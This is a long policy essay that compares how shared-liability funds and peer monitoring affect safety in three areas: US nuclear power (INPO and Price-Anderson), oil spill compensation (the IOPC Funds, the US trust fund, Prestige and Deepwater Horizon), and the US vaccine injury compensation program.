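Most measures of reactor performance improved greatly after 1979. *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, from World Nuclear News, reports figures that INPO's president gave the Deepwater Horizon commission. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced 91% and usually had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

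These figures compare the industry with its own past. Every plant belonged to INPO, so there were no similar plants without peer inspections to serve as a comparison. Some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because the NRC was also imposing new requirements and owners were gaining experience.

Khan's (1998) MIT master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, tried to isolate INPO's contribution by modeling how information moves through the industry. In the model, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). This makes it more plausible that sharing lessons helps, but the result depends on the model's assumptions about how much plants learn from each other, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of real plants would be.

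None of these measures directly tracks the risk of a catastrophe. The United States has had no accident on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima, but it might not have had one even without INPO. In the 46 years since INPO began, about 100 US reactors have run for a total of roughly 4,600 reactor-years. At the worldwide rate of two such accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none in 4,600 is about 63%.

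### Whether shared liability explains the monitoring

Faure and Skogh (1992) argued in *Compensation for Damages Caused by Nuclear Accidents* that owners who shared the cost of accidents would start to control one another. They proposed a compulsory fund for European reactors in which each of 100 plants would guarantee up to $1 billion, enough to cover a $100 billion accident. If a French reactor did $60 billion of damage, each plant would owe $600 million, and Sweden's twelve plants would owe $7.2 billion in total.

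Faure and Skogh expected the fund to refuse membership to unsafe plants, which then could not operate. It might also charge more for plants with riskier designs or near cities. They thought the industry would be good at this because it knows much more about its risks than outsiders. In *The Coverage of the Nuclear Risk in Europe*, Faure and Fiore (2008) later examined what a similar arrangement would cost operators. They saw it as a possible replacement for Europe's insurance pools, which were expensive and covered too little damage.

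In *Evaluating policies to attain the optimal exposure to nuclear risk*, Eberl and Jus objected that the incentive to monitor weakens as a pool grows, since each member bears a smaller share of the losses and has more plants to watch. Government support would weaken the incentive further. Faure and Skogh expected the Swedish state to reinsure most of the $7.2 billion, which would give the Swedish owners much less reason to worry about a reactor in France.

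Eberl and Jus would have investors judge the risk instead. Each owner would have to sell about $100 million of bonds that lose their value if its plant has a severe accident. Investors would demand more interest from plants they considered dangerous, and the government would use that interest to set an annual fee for each plant. Rivals would not have to inspect each other, but investors would still need some way to find out how safe each plant was.

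The American owners' behavior does not fit the shared-liability theory very well. Congress made them share the cost of large accidents in 1975, but they did little to monitor each other for the next four years. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and described the industry's safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling. Officials told him that each company had behaved like an "island unto itself." The owners created INPO nine months after the accident, which had cost them nothing under the shared-liability rules. At the time, those rules exposed them to only $5 million per reactor, and Congress did not greatly increase the amount until 1988, when INPO was already well established.

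The later, larger charges would not easily have justified INPO's cost either. Around 2010 an owner could owe about $112 million per reactor after a catastrophe at any of the country's 104 reactors. If each reactor had one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe each year, the expected charge was

104 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × $112 million ≈ $1.2 million per reactor per year

INPO cost about $950,000 per reactor, so it would have had to prevent four-fifths of catastrophes to pay for itself through lower charges alone.

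NEIL gives owners another shared cost to worry about, and its rules help keep them in INPO. But the owners created NEIL in 1980, after INPO, so NEIL cannot be the reason they began inspecting each other.

### Reputation, outages and the regulator

Fear for the industry's reputation fits the timing much better. Rees wrote that the owners united against the unsafe companies among them, which threatened them all. Michael Morris, who ran a company that owned a nuclear plant in Michigan, made the same point in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010): "The industry knows we sink or swim together." Executives may exaggerate how much they care about safety, but they had good reason to fear another accident. Three Mile Island had halted the construction of new plants, and a second accident might have led the government to close existing ones.

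Owners also save money when their plants run reliably. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO covers its cost if it prevents one such shutdown per reactor every ten years. An owner gets this benefit regardless of what happens at other plants, so it has a reason to follow INPO's advice even if it cares nothing about the other owners.

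A strong regulator strengthened both of these motives. When the NRC closed Peach Bottom over poor management, it cost Philadelphia Electric $250 million, fifty times what the company could then have owed per reactor for another company's disaster. Electric utilities have done worse at policing themselves without a regulator. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported that they successfully opposed government rules on toxic coal ash and managed it under a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

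### What happened when the plants began to compete

In the 1980s most reactors belonged to local monopolies. An owner could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant in another state without losing customers, and state regulators generally let it recover its costs through electricity prices. But from the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

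*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this by comparing changes in safety at the plants that were sold with changes at those that were not. Because this method subtracts nationwide trends, it avoids the main weakness of INPO's before-and-after figures. Hausman found that the sold plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer malfunctions that forced unplanned changes in power, and that their workers received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare, but the sold plants did not become less safe even though they produced substantially more electricity.

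Lei and Tsai (*Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, 2019) rechecked Hausman's results for unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller improvement, which lost statistical significance when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. The evidence that competition improved safety is therefore weak, but neither analysis found that competition made safety worse.

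Hausman's explanation was that a company selling power at market prices loses its profit whenever its plant is shut, whereas a regulated utility can pass on many of its costs. If the improvement was real, it supports the view that expensive outages encourage care. Neither shared liability nor INPO membership can explain the difference, because both groups of plants owed the same charges under Price-Anderson and INPO inspected them all.

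Hausman warned that the result depends on a regulator willing to close unsafe plants and might not hold for a plant near retirement, whose owner has few future profits to protect. It is also impossible to tell from the data whether the risk of a catastrophe changed. Since legal limits on liability protect owners from most of the cost of a catastrophe, Hausman thought strict safety regulation was still necessary.

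Power companies may also find it unusually easy to inspect one another even when they compete. They sell an identical product and use similar reactors, so an inspector from a rival learns little that would help their own company win customers. The official in charge of regulating offshore drilling doubted that oil companies would open their rigs to one another so readily, because their technology is more varied and more secret. AI developers' trade secrets would pose the same problem.

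### New companies outside the system

The arrangement is under strain as technology start-ups enter the nuclear industry. Camacho reported in April 2026 that every American utility with a nuclear plant still belonged to INPO. But of the nine companies in a federal program to test new reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Another hoped to join that year, and several said they might. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

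These companies could free-ride on the industry's good reputation or ruin it with one accident. Insurers may eventually push them to join INPO, because insurers use its standards to decide which reactors to cover and how much to charge. The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and has described INPO's inspections as far more intrusive than the NRC's own.

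## Oil spills: the international tanker funds and the US trust fund

Two large funds compensate people harmed by oil spills. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) cover spills from tankers in 123 countries and collect money from companies that receive oil by sea. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund covers spills in American waters and has relied mainly on a federal tax on each barrel of oil. Unlike the nuclear pool, which charges reactor operators, the oil funds charge companies for handling oil, whether or not they operate a ship or a well. Neither oil fund's charge depends on anyone's safety record.

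Tanker spills have fallen by more than 90% since the 1970s, though the funds probably did not cause that fall. In theory, flat levies like these should weaken the incentive to take care the most, but the funds weakened it less than the theory suggests because they mostly pay for harm that shipowners would not have paid for anyway.

### How the international system pays

Governments began designing the system after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Under the current liability convention, from 1992, a tanker's owner is strictly liable for oil pollution. According to IOPC Funds (2025), the only exceptions are for war, grave natural disasters, sabotage by others, and public authorities' failure to maintain lights and other navigational aids.

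Owners accepted strict liability in return for a cap that rises with the size of the ship. The conventions set the cap in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth about $1.33. An owner loses the cap only if it caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that the damage would probably result. If the damage exceeds the cap, the 1992 Fund pays the excess up to a fixed total. Thirty-four countries have also joined a Supplementary Fund, which adds a third layer of compensation.

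| Layer | Who pays | Total available once this layer is included |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | The owner's insurer | SDR 4.5 million ($6 million) for the smallest tankers, up to SDR 89.8 million ($120 million) for the largest |
| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers in 123 countries | SDR 203 million ($271 million) |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in 34 countries | SDR 750 million ($1 billion) |

Suppose a tanker of 43,000 gross tons spills oil that causes $500 million of damage. The owner's insurer pays about $38 million and the 1992 Fund pays $233 million. The Supplementary Fund pays the remaining $229 million if the affected country has joined it; otherwise, victims don't receive that money.

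The insurer is usually a protection and indemnity club, a mutual insurer owned by shipowners. Members pay premiums known as calls, and a club that runs short can demand more. The main clubs also share one another's large claims. Clubs inspect ships and charge more to members with bad claims records, which makes them the part of the system most like a risk-rated pool. But their premiums reflect only the claims they expect to pay, and because the owner's liability is capped, those claims exclude most of the cost of a very large spill.

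Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year must contribute to the 1992 Fund. IOPC Funds (2025) explain how the levy works. A general levy covers running costs and roughly the first £4 million of each spill. If a spill costs more, the Fund charges a retrospective premium on the oil that each company received in the year before the accident. The formula is

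company's levy = total levy × (oil the company received ÷ oil received in all member countries)

The Fund set a general levy of £8 million and levies totaling £26.5 million for three spills, all due by March 2026. A company whose imports had stayed steady would owe about 2.4 pence a tonne, or roughly 3 cents. A tonne of crude is worth about $500 at $70 a barrel.

The levy is based on how much oil a company receives, not on the risk of a spill. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that companies in India received 17% of the contributing oil in 2024. They would therefore pay about 17% of the Fund's costs for a spill off Spain or Singapore, even though an Indian refinery has no say in how another company's tanker is maintained. Russia, one of the world's largest oil exporters, received no contributing oil.

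Some oil companies do have influence over tanker safety, because they choose which ships to hire. Since 1993 the major ones have shared inspection reports on tankers. But the levy gives them little reason to do this, since a company that received 1% of the contributing oil would save only 1% of what the Fund would have paid for a spill it prevented. Companies have stronger reasons to inspect tankers, which are to protect their own cargo and reputation and to avoid lawsuits.

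### *Erika* and *Prestige*

The *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Claimants asked for about €389 million, but the owner's insurer and the 1992 Fund had about €185 million between them. The conventions require the Fund to treat all claimants equally. Paying early claimants in full could have left too little for later ones, so the Fund at first paid only half of each approved claim. It later raised the share, and MarineLink's *IOPCF Issues Update* (2002) reported that payments were still at 80% almost three years after the spill. The Fund began paying claims in full in 2003.

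The Fund could pay the claims it accepted in full partly because the French government and the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, agreed to have their own claims paid last. It also rejected or reduced many claims, so people did not always receive the full amount they said they had lost. The Fund and the insurer paid about €130 million on some 5,900 claims. Oil receivers had paid £118 million in levies for the *Erika*, and the Fund later returned £51.2 million of that.

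The *Prestige* did far more damage. It broke up and sank off Spain in November 2002, spilling about 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil that also reached France and Portugal. The total compensation available was €171.5 million, of which the owner's share was only €22.8 million. The Fund initially limited payments to 15% of losses, a decision France's environment minister called premature. By September 2005, the Spanish government had claimed €662.5 million and received €57.6 million, according to IOPC Funds (2005).

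The 15% limit turned out to be nearly right. According to IOPC Funds (2022), Spain's Supreme Court valued the losses in 2018 at €1.44 billion, with €885 million for pollution damage and €554 million for moral damage and harm to the environment itself. The conventions do not cover the second kind of loss. The Fund calculated that claimants in the Spanish case should get 15.22% of what it owed them in principle, and it made its last payment, of €27.2 million, into court in April 2019, more than 16 years after the spill. In France, it could pay 30% of established losses because the French government had again agreed to wait.

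The cases also led to higher limits. After the *Erika* spill, governments agreed to raise the limits of the first two layers by about 50%, but the increase took effect in November 2003, a year too late for victims of the *Prestige*. The Supplementary Fund followed in 2005. Its limit would have been roughly enough to cover all the pollution damage from the *Prestige*, but no spill since then has been large enough to need the fund.

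The system looks better in smaller spills. The *Princess Empress*, a tanker of 508 gross tons, sank in the Philippines in February 2023. By the end of 2025 the Fund and the owner's club had registered 40,842 claims, mostly from people in the fishing industry, and had paid 36,873 of them. They opened a local office so that claimants did not have to deal with offices in London or hire lawyers. Since 1978 the IOPC Funds have paid £823 million in compensation for spills of all sizes.

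### What a careless shipowner loses

The *Prestige* figures show how weak the financial incentive can be. A repair that cut the yearly chance of such a spill by 1 in 1,000 would have prevented €1.44 million of expected harm a year. It would have saved the owner or its insurer about €23,000, oil receivers about €149,000, and victims the other €1.27 million. Even if the club had perfectly adjusted the owner's premium for the repair, the owner would have gained less than two cents for each euro of harm prevented. The corresponding figure for an American reactor owner was six cents.

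The Spanish court ruled that the owner had lost the right to the cap and that its insurer, the London P&I Club, was liable up to the $1 billion limit of its policy. But the club's rules said it would reimburse an owner only after the owner had paid its victims, which this owner had not done. *Prestige oil spill aftermath continues to linger* (Cyprus Shipping News, 2023) reports that an English court relied on that point in 2023 when it refused to enforce the Spanish judgment. The refusal made it hard for Spain to collect the award in the club's home country.

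Removing the liability cap alone might not help much, because many tankers belong to companies that own nothing else. The *Erika*'s registered owner was one such company. Once its ship has sunk, a company like this can pay damages only through its compulsory insurance, so the amount of insurance the law requires matters more than the limit on its liability. The conventions require insurance only up to the cap.

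Recourse claims have not filled the gap. The 1992 Fund sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had inspected and certified the *Prestige*, in a French court in 2012. The bureau claimed immunity as an agent of the ship's flag state, among other defenses. Spain had already lost a similar case in New York, where judges found too little evidence that the bureau had been reckless. The French court ruled that the Fund had sued too late, and according to IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025), the Fund was appealing 23 years after the spill. A claim this slow and uncertain can hardly influence how carefully an inspector checks a ship's hull.

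French prosecutors had more success over the *Erika*. The courts convicted Total, the ship's owner and the Italian company that had certified the ship. In 2012 France's highest court also held Total civilly liable, finding that it had been reckless in vetting the ship. These rulings gave oil companies a direct reason to be careful about the tankers they hire, which the levy had not done.

The clubs have voluntarily accepted a larger share of the cost of some spills. Under an agreement for small tankers, owners and their clubs reimburse the 1992 Fund up to a total contribution of SDR 20 million, more than four times the legal minimum. The agreement applied to the *Terranova*, a 498-ton tanker that capsized in Manila Bay in July 2024. Under a companion agreement, they repay half of whatever the Supplementary Fund pays out. Shipowners offered these terms while governments were considering whether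 to change the conventions and oil companies wanted a fairer division of the cost. The agreements show that companies paying into a fund can bargain for the party that causes the harm to bear more of the loss.

Some owners bear none of the cost of their spills. In February 2024 a barge called the *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and spilled about 4,650 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators still do not know who owned it. Angolan authorities arrested the tug that had been towing it, but the tug escaped in November 2024 and has not been found. The 1992 Fund provided compensation as intended, paying 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (about $6.5 million) by the end of 2025, but the owner has paid nothing and apparently never will.

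Member governments worry that there will be more cases like the *Gulfstream*. Many old tankers now carry oil in defiance of international sanctions, often with doubtful insurance or none. If one of them causes a major spill, oil receivers will have to cover the shipowner's share as well as their own. A larger fund would compensate more of the victims, but it would not make these owners more careful. Coastal countries could do more by refusing entry to ships without valid insurance, although many of these ships pass by without calling at a port.

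### Countries that do not report their oil

The Fund can bill a company only if it knows how much oil the company received. Governments are supposed to report this every year, but at the end of 2025, 30 member countries had reports outstanding. The Dominican Republic was missing 26 years of reports, Syria 16 and Albania 12. This is a form of free-riding, because a country that doesn't report keeps its coast covered while its oil importers pay nothing and everyone else pays slightly more.

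The amounts that go unreported are probably small. IOPC Funds (2025) estimated that the reports received by October 2025 covered 97% of the oil expected for 2024, because nearly all the large importers report. If no levy were ever paid on the other 3%, the levy on everyone else would rise by about 3%. The Fund has collected 99.58% of everything it has charged since it began, which is a good record for a fund with no police or courts of its own. But its levies are tiny relative to the value of the oil, so companies gain little by refusing to pay. A levy large enough to matter to an importer might be harder to collect.

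Punishing free-riders is awkward because the Fund exists to help victims. If a country's reports or its companies' payments fall two years behind, the Fund defers the government's own claims until the country catches up. Sixteen countries were in this position at the end of 2025. The Fund still pays fishermen and hotel owners there, who are not to blame. Since 2023 it has also been able to bill companies using estimates, and Panama and Senegal have now sent in their missing reports. In November 2025 members adopted another rule that lets them decide, case by case, what to do when a country's failure to report has cost the Fund money.

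Another 38 members received no oil that counted toward the levy in 2024. They include Trinidad and Tobago, where the *Gulfstream* sank. The fund protects these countries, most of which are small or poor, even though their companies contribute nothing. The rules allow this, and importers elsewhere accept it partly because their oil has to pass other countries' coasts to reach them.

### The American fund

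The United States never joined the international system. Congress instead passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989. The Act covers drilling rigs and onshore facilities as well as ships. Whoever owns or operates the source of a spill is strictly liable for the cleanup and the damage.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund supplements this liability. The Coast Guard can use the fund to begin a cleanup before finding out who was responsible. People with losses must usually claim from the spiller first. If it does not settle within 90 days, they can turn to the fund, which pays them and takes over their claim. The government then bills the spiller for the full cost of the cleanup and compensation, up to the legal cap, without having to prove fault.

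The US caps on liability are higher than the international ones. Under limits that took effect in 2023, the owner of a large double-hulled tanker can owe up to $2,500 per gross ton. A ship the size of the *Prestige* would have a limit of about $107 million, nearly three times the international figure. The operator of an offshore well must pay the whole cost of the cleanup, plus up to about $168 million for other damage. The caps do not apply if the spill resulted from gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. Accident investigations often find a breach of some rule, so a company cannot count on the cap to protect it. The fund can spend up to $1.5 billion on one spill.

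The US trust fund's money came mainly from a tax of 9 cents a barrel on domestic crude oil and imported petroleum products. That was about 66 cents a tonne, some twenty times the latest international levy. The fund's balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

The tax expired on December 31, 2025 (IRS, 2026), and was still lapsed in June 2026. It had also expired in 1994 and 2018, and Congress revived it both times, according to The Tax Adviser. The trust fund's 2024 balance could pay for six spills at the maximum amount. So as far as compensation is concerned, it seems premature to argue, as an opinion article on the news site Common Dreams did, that the lapse exposes the country to unnecessary risk from major spills. The lapse also doesn't change the incentive to take care,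 since a spiller still owes the same damages.

The government is more likely to get its money back if the spiller is known, solvent and below its liability cap. *Maritime Transportation*, a 2007 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined 51 spills since 1990 that had each cost more than $1 million. It estimated their total cost at $860 million to $1.1 billion, of which the spillers had paid 72% to 78% and the fund had paid the rest. After the *Prestige* sank, the owner's insurer contributed 13% of the money available under the conventions, and that money covered only a small part of the damage.

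### Who paid for Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico, and the well beneath it leaked oil for 87 days. The cap on damages for an offshore well was then $75 million. BP, the well's operator and main owner, had costs of about $65 billion before tax, including a settlement of about $20 billion with the federal government and five states.

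The trust fund advanced money for the government's response and sent BP the bills, which BP paid. At the time the fund could spend no more than $1 billion on any one spill, so it could not have covered the full cost of the disaster. BP also collected $4 billion from Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well, and about $1.1 billion from MOEX, which owned a tenth. Oil companies that had nothing to do with the well paid no special charge.

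BP paid far more than the $75 million liability cap for several reasons. The cap did not apply to cleanup costs or fines. BP waived it for other damage within weeks, under heavy political pressure, and a federal judge later found the company grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap anyway. BP was also able to raise the money by selling assets worth tens of billions of dollars and suspending its dividend, and it survived.

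A smaller company could have caused the same disaster and paid very little. The law requires the operator of an offshore well to prove that it can pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the size of the possible spill. A safety device that cut the chance of a $65 billion accident by 1 in 10,000 would save BP $6.5 million on average, but would save a company with $500 million in assets only $50,000. If that company went bankrupt, the trust fund would pay up to its limit and most of the loss would fall on the Gulf's residents and on taxpayers. Deepwater Horizon is therefore good evidence that strict liability can make a rich company pay for a catastrophe, but it does little to show that the American system is ready for one caused by a company that can't pay.

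The BP spill also shows that the threat of large liability does not always prevent an accident. BP had tens of billions of dollars to lose, and its managers and contractors still made a series of bad decisions about the well, several of which saved time or money. The people who make such decisions may not know how much risk they are adding and will not personally pay the damages.

### Why tanker spills fell

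ITOPF, a nonprofit that tanker owners and their insurers fund to advise on spills, has kept records since 1970. Tanker spills of more than 7 tonnes averaged about 79 a year in the 1970s, 45 in the 1980s, 36 in the 1990s, 18 in the 2000s and 6 in the 2010s. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* shows little further change in the last decade. Tankers had six such spills in 2025 and lost about 4,000 tonnes of oil in total that year, a sixteenth of what the *Prestige* spilled.

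Flat levies were in place for nearly all of this period. The international fund began work in 1978 and the American one in 1990. If the levies made shipowners less careful, the effect was too small to prevent a very large improvement. A smaller effect can't be ruled out, because nobody knows how many spills there would have been without the funds. The figures also don't cover drilling. Our World in Data's *Track oil spills from tankers since the 1970s* (2026) notes that they exclude pipelines and offshore platforms, including Deepwater Horizon.

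Better ships explain part of the fall. A double hull puts a second layer of steel between the oil and the sea. The United States required one on new tankers from 1990, and most other countries followed within a few years. After the *Erika* and *Prestige* spills, both from single-hulled tankers, governments sped up the retirement of the older ships. *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) compared accidents in Coast Guard records and estimated that a double hull reduces the amount of oil spilled by 62% on average for tankers, but only 20% for barges.

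That estimate covers only the size of a spill after an accident, so it leaves out anything that made accidents rarer. Almost half of the total fall had happened by the 1980s, before any country required double hulls and before the Oil Pollution Act raised liability, so neither can explain the early progress. The Act also applied only in American waters, while the improvement was worldwide.

Other changes fit the earlier dates better. In the 1970s governments agreed on new international rules for tanker design and equipment, and set up separate shipping lanes in crowded waters. European countries began coordinated inspections of foreign ships in their ports in 1982. There is some direct evidence that inspection works. *The Costs and Benefits of Oil Spill Prevention and Enforcement* (Cohen, 1986) found that ships and terminals in American ports in the 1970s spilled less oil when the Coast Guard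 monitored more of their transfers. Most transfer spills are small, however, and the result may not apply to a tanker breaking up in a storm.

Neither study measures the effect of the funds or of spiller liability. Separating the four influences would require places that had one without the others, but most countries tightened several rules at about the same time. Researchers also cannot easily compare ships under the American and international systems, because the same tanker may visit Texas one month and Rotterdam the next.

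The funds' structure is a better reason to doubt that they did much harm. The 1992 Fund mostly pays for damage above the owner's liability cap, or damage by owners who cannot pay. Without the Fund but with the same cap, the owner of a ship like the *Prestige* would owe the same amount, and the victims would go uncompensated for the rest. The cap and owners' lack of assets, rather than the Fund, weaken the incentive to take care. The US fund does even less harm because it recovers its money from any solvent spiller that has not reached its liability cap. Some state funds for leaking fuel tanks are a harder test of whether flat fees weaken care, because they pay cleanup bills that tank owners would otherwise owe.

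The international fund may have indirectly made shipowners less careful, because governments might never have accepted such low caps on shipowners' liability if victims had not had another source of money. The two conventions were a package in which shipowners agreed to strict liability and oil companies agreed to pay for the largest spills. The fund reduced prevention if governments would otherwise have set a much higher cap backed by compulsory insurance, but not if they would have kept the old law, under which victims had to prove fault and owners could limit their liability to even less.

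## Vaccine injuries: a levy on every dose in place of lawsuits

Americans injured by routine vaccines claim compensation from a federal fund, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, instead of suing the manufacturer. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the fund. Congress created the program in 1986 because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the business.

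Unlike the nuclear and oil funds, which mostly pay for harm beyond what the responsible company owes, the vaccine fund pays from the first dollar, and the law shields manufacturers from most claims. The system is therefore close to a flat levy under which manufacturers bear none of the loss, which in theory gives them the least reason to be careful. There is no good evidence that vaccines became less safe as a result, but the few studies of this are weak, and regulators control vaccines far more tightly than most products.

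### The lawsuits of the 1980s

Some parents blamed DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), for seizures and lasting disabilities in their children. Later research found little evidence that it caused permanent brain damage, but juries had to decide without that research. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts the history in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Families filed nine lawsuits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated that it could owe 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 caused a national shortage. A dose that had cost well under a dollar in the early 1980s cost more than $11 by 1986, mostly because Lederle was setting money aside for damages.

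Most courts did not hold a manufacturer liable for the unavoidable side effects of a properly made vaccine if it had given a proper warning. But the National Research Council's *Liability for the Production and Sale of Vaccines* (1985) describes two appeals court rulings that made the warning very hard to give. The first, in 1974, concerned a girl in Texas who caught polio after taking Wyeth's oral vaccine at a county clinic. Wyeth had enclosed a warning with the vaccine and had no part in running the clinic. The court still held the company liable because nobody had warned the girl's parents, although polio was spreading in the area and they would probably have accepted the vaccine anyway. In 1977 the same court upheld a verdict for a mother who apparently caught polio from her vaccinated child, although the child's own pediatrician had given the vaccine and had received the manufacturer's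 warning.

Juries also began to second-guess national vaccine policy. Edmund Kitch's 1985 article, in the Cato Institute's archive, describes two verdicts from 1984. One jury awarded $1.3 million after hearing the argument that the country should be using a vaccine Eli Lilly had abandoned when government reviewers questioned whether it worked. Another awarded $10 million based on the argument that doctors should be using a different polio vaccine.

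Full liability encourages companies to take care, but it can also lead them to stop selling a product, which is a serious problem with vaccines. A manufacturer earns the price of each dose but nothing from the people who never catch the disease because their neighbors are immune. If it has to pay for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit, it may stop making a vaccine that does far more good than harm. The problem is worse if juries also make it pay for illnesses the vaccine did not cause.

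The judge in the Texas case had suggested that manufacturers should pay for these rare injuries and recover the cost through higher prices. Congress adopted a similar idea in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, but it spread the cost through a tax and took most of the decisions away from juries.

### How a claim works

A claimant files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services in the US Court of Federal Claims, and the manufacturer takes no part. Anyone who wants more than $1,000 must go through this process before suing the manufacturer or the person who gave the vaccine. Reviewers at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the program, examine the medical records.

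The claimant's burden of proof depends on the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the covered vaccines, the injuries associated with each, and how soon those injuries should appear. If a claim matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury, and the government must prove that something else did. Otherwise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), the claimant must offer a medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing. In either case, the claimant doesn't have to show that the vaccine was defective or that the manufacturer was careless.

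A special master, a court officer who works much like a judge, decides the claim, sometimes without a hearing. Awards for medical care and lost earnings have no overall limit, but HRSA (2025) lists a maximum of $250,000 for pain and suffering and a fixed $250,000 for a death. Congress set both amounts in 1986, and inflation has since cut their value by about two-thirds. The fund also pays claimants' lawyers, even when the claim fails, as long as it was reasonable.

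The claimant can then accept the decision, or reject it and sue. A claimant who has waited more than 240 days without a decision can also withdraw and sue. Government records from around 2010 showed that 99.8% of successful claimants had accepted their awards.

People whose petitions are rejected can still sue, but only on limited grounds. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a DTP dose in April 1992. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, and a special master rejected it in 2002. They sued the manufacturer in 2005, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective. In 2011, when Hannah was 19, the Supreme Court ruled that the 1986 act did not allow such a claim.

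### Who gets paid, and how fast

By August 2026 the program had decided 26,670 petitions, compensated half of them, and paid out about $5.7 billion, including lawyers' fees, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The success rate is now much higher. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) lists awards in 1,452 of the 1,713 cases decided from June 2024 to November 2025, or 85%. The lifetime rate is lower partly because of about 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism. Special masters rejected the link in every test case, and the program dismissed more than 4,300 petitions of all kinds in 2011 and 2012.

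An award does not prove that a vaccine caused an injury. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that it did. Even counting all of them, the program compensated only about two people for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024. (HRSA's own summary gives the figure as one, but its tables show 11,050 awards for 5.65 billion doses.)

Congress wanted most decisions within 240 days, but they take two to three years on average. The law allows only eight special masters, and in September 2025 they had more than 3,400 petitions waiting. New petitions had risen 62% in a decade.

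The fund now holds more than $4 billion, so a lack of money does not explain the delays. At 75 cents per disease, the doses distributed from 2006 to 2024 would have raised about $6.2 billion, while the fund paid out $3.7 billion. Congress could pay for more special masters and higher limits on awards without raising the tax. Lawyers received 31% of the fund's payments in fiscal 2025, a large share for a system meant to be simpler than a lawsuit.

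### What a safer vaccine saves its manufacturer

The tax rises with the number of diseases a vaccine prevents, regardless of how many people it injures. The table uses HRSA's figures to compare the tax with awards for petitions filed from 2006 to 2024.

| Vaccine | First licensed | Tax per dose | Awards per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | Before 1986 | $0.75 | 3.1 |
| Tetanus and diphtheria | Before 1986 | $1.50 | 1.4 |
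| Measles, mumps and rubella | Before 1986 | $2.25 | 1.2 |
| Tetanus, diphtheria and pertussis, for adolescents and adults | After 1986 | $2.25 | 2.6 |
| HPV | After 1986 | $0.75 | 1.3 |
| Chickenpox | After 1986 | $0.75 | 0.4 |
| Rotavirus | After 1986 | $0.75 | 0.4 |

The tax on an influenza vaccine is a third of the tax on a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but the influenza vaccine leads to more than two and a half times as many awards per dose.

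Suppose a manufacturer could redesign a vaccine for $1 million a year and prevent $10 million of injuries. If it were liable for those injuries, the redesign would save it a net $9 million a year. Under the program, the redesign wouldn't change its tax, so it would lose $1 million a year. The reactor and tanker owners in the earlier examples at least saved a few cents for each dollar of harm they prevented.

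Manufacturers may not bear the tax either. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her *Bruesewitz* dissent that purchasers pay it as part of the vaccine's price. The tax would cost manufacturers money only if it led people to buy fewer vaccines, and she saw no evidence that it did.

The original tax was closer to a risk-rated contribution. Until 1997 Congress charged $4.56 for a dose of DTP, which had led to many claims, and only 6 cents for a vaccine without the pertussis component. But every manufacturer of the same type of vaccine paid the same rate, so none could lower its tax by making a safer version.

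The government could probably do better today, because with about 1,000 awards a year it has far more information about injuries than a nuclear pool will ever have about meltdowns. HRSA combines the dose figures for all manufacturers of a vaccine to protect their confidentiality, so outsiders cannot compare one company with another. Even with better data, charging manufacturers for every award would be unfair, because many recent claims are for shoulder injuries from a badly placed needle, which better vaccine design would not prevent.

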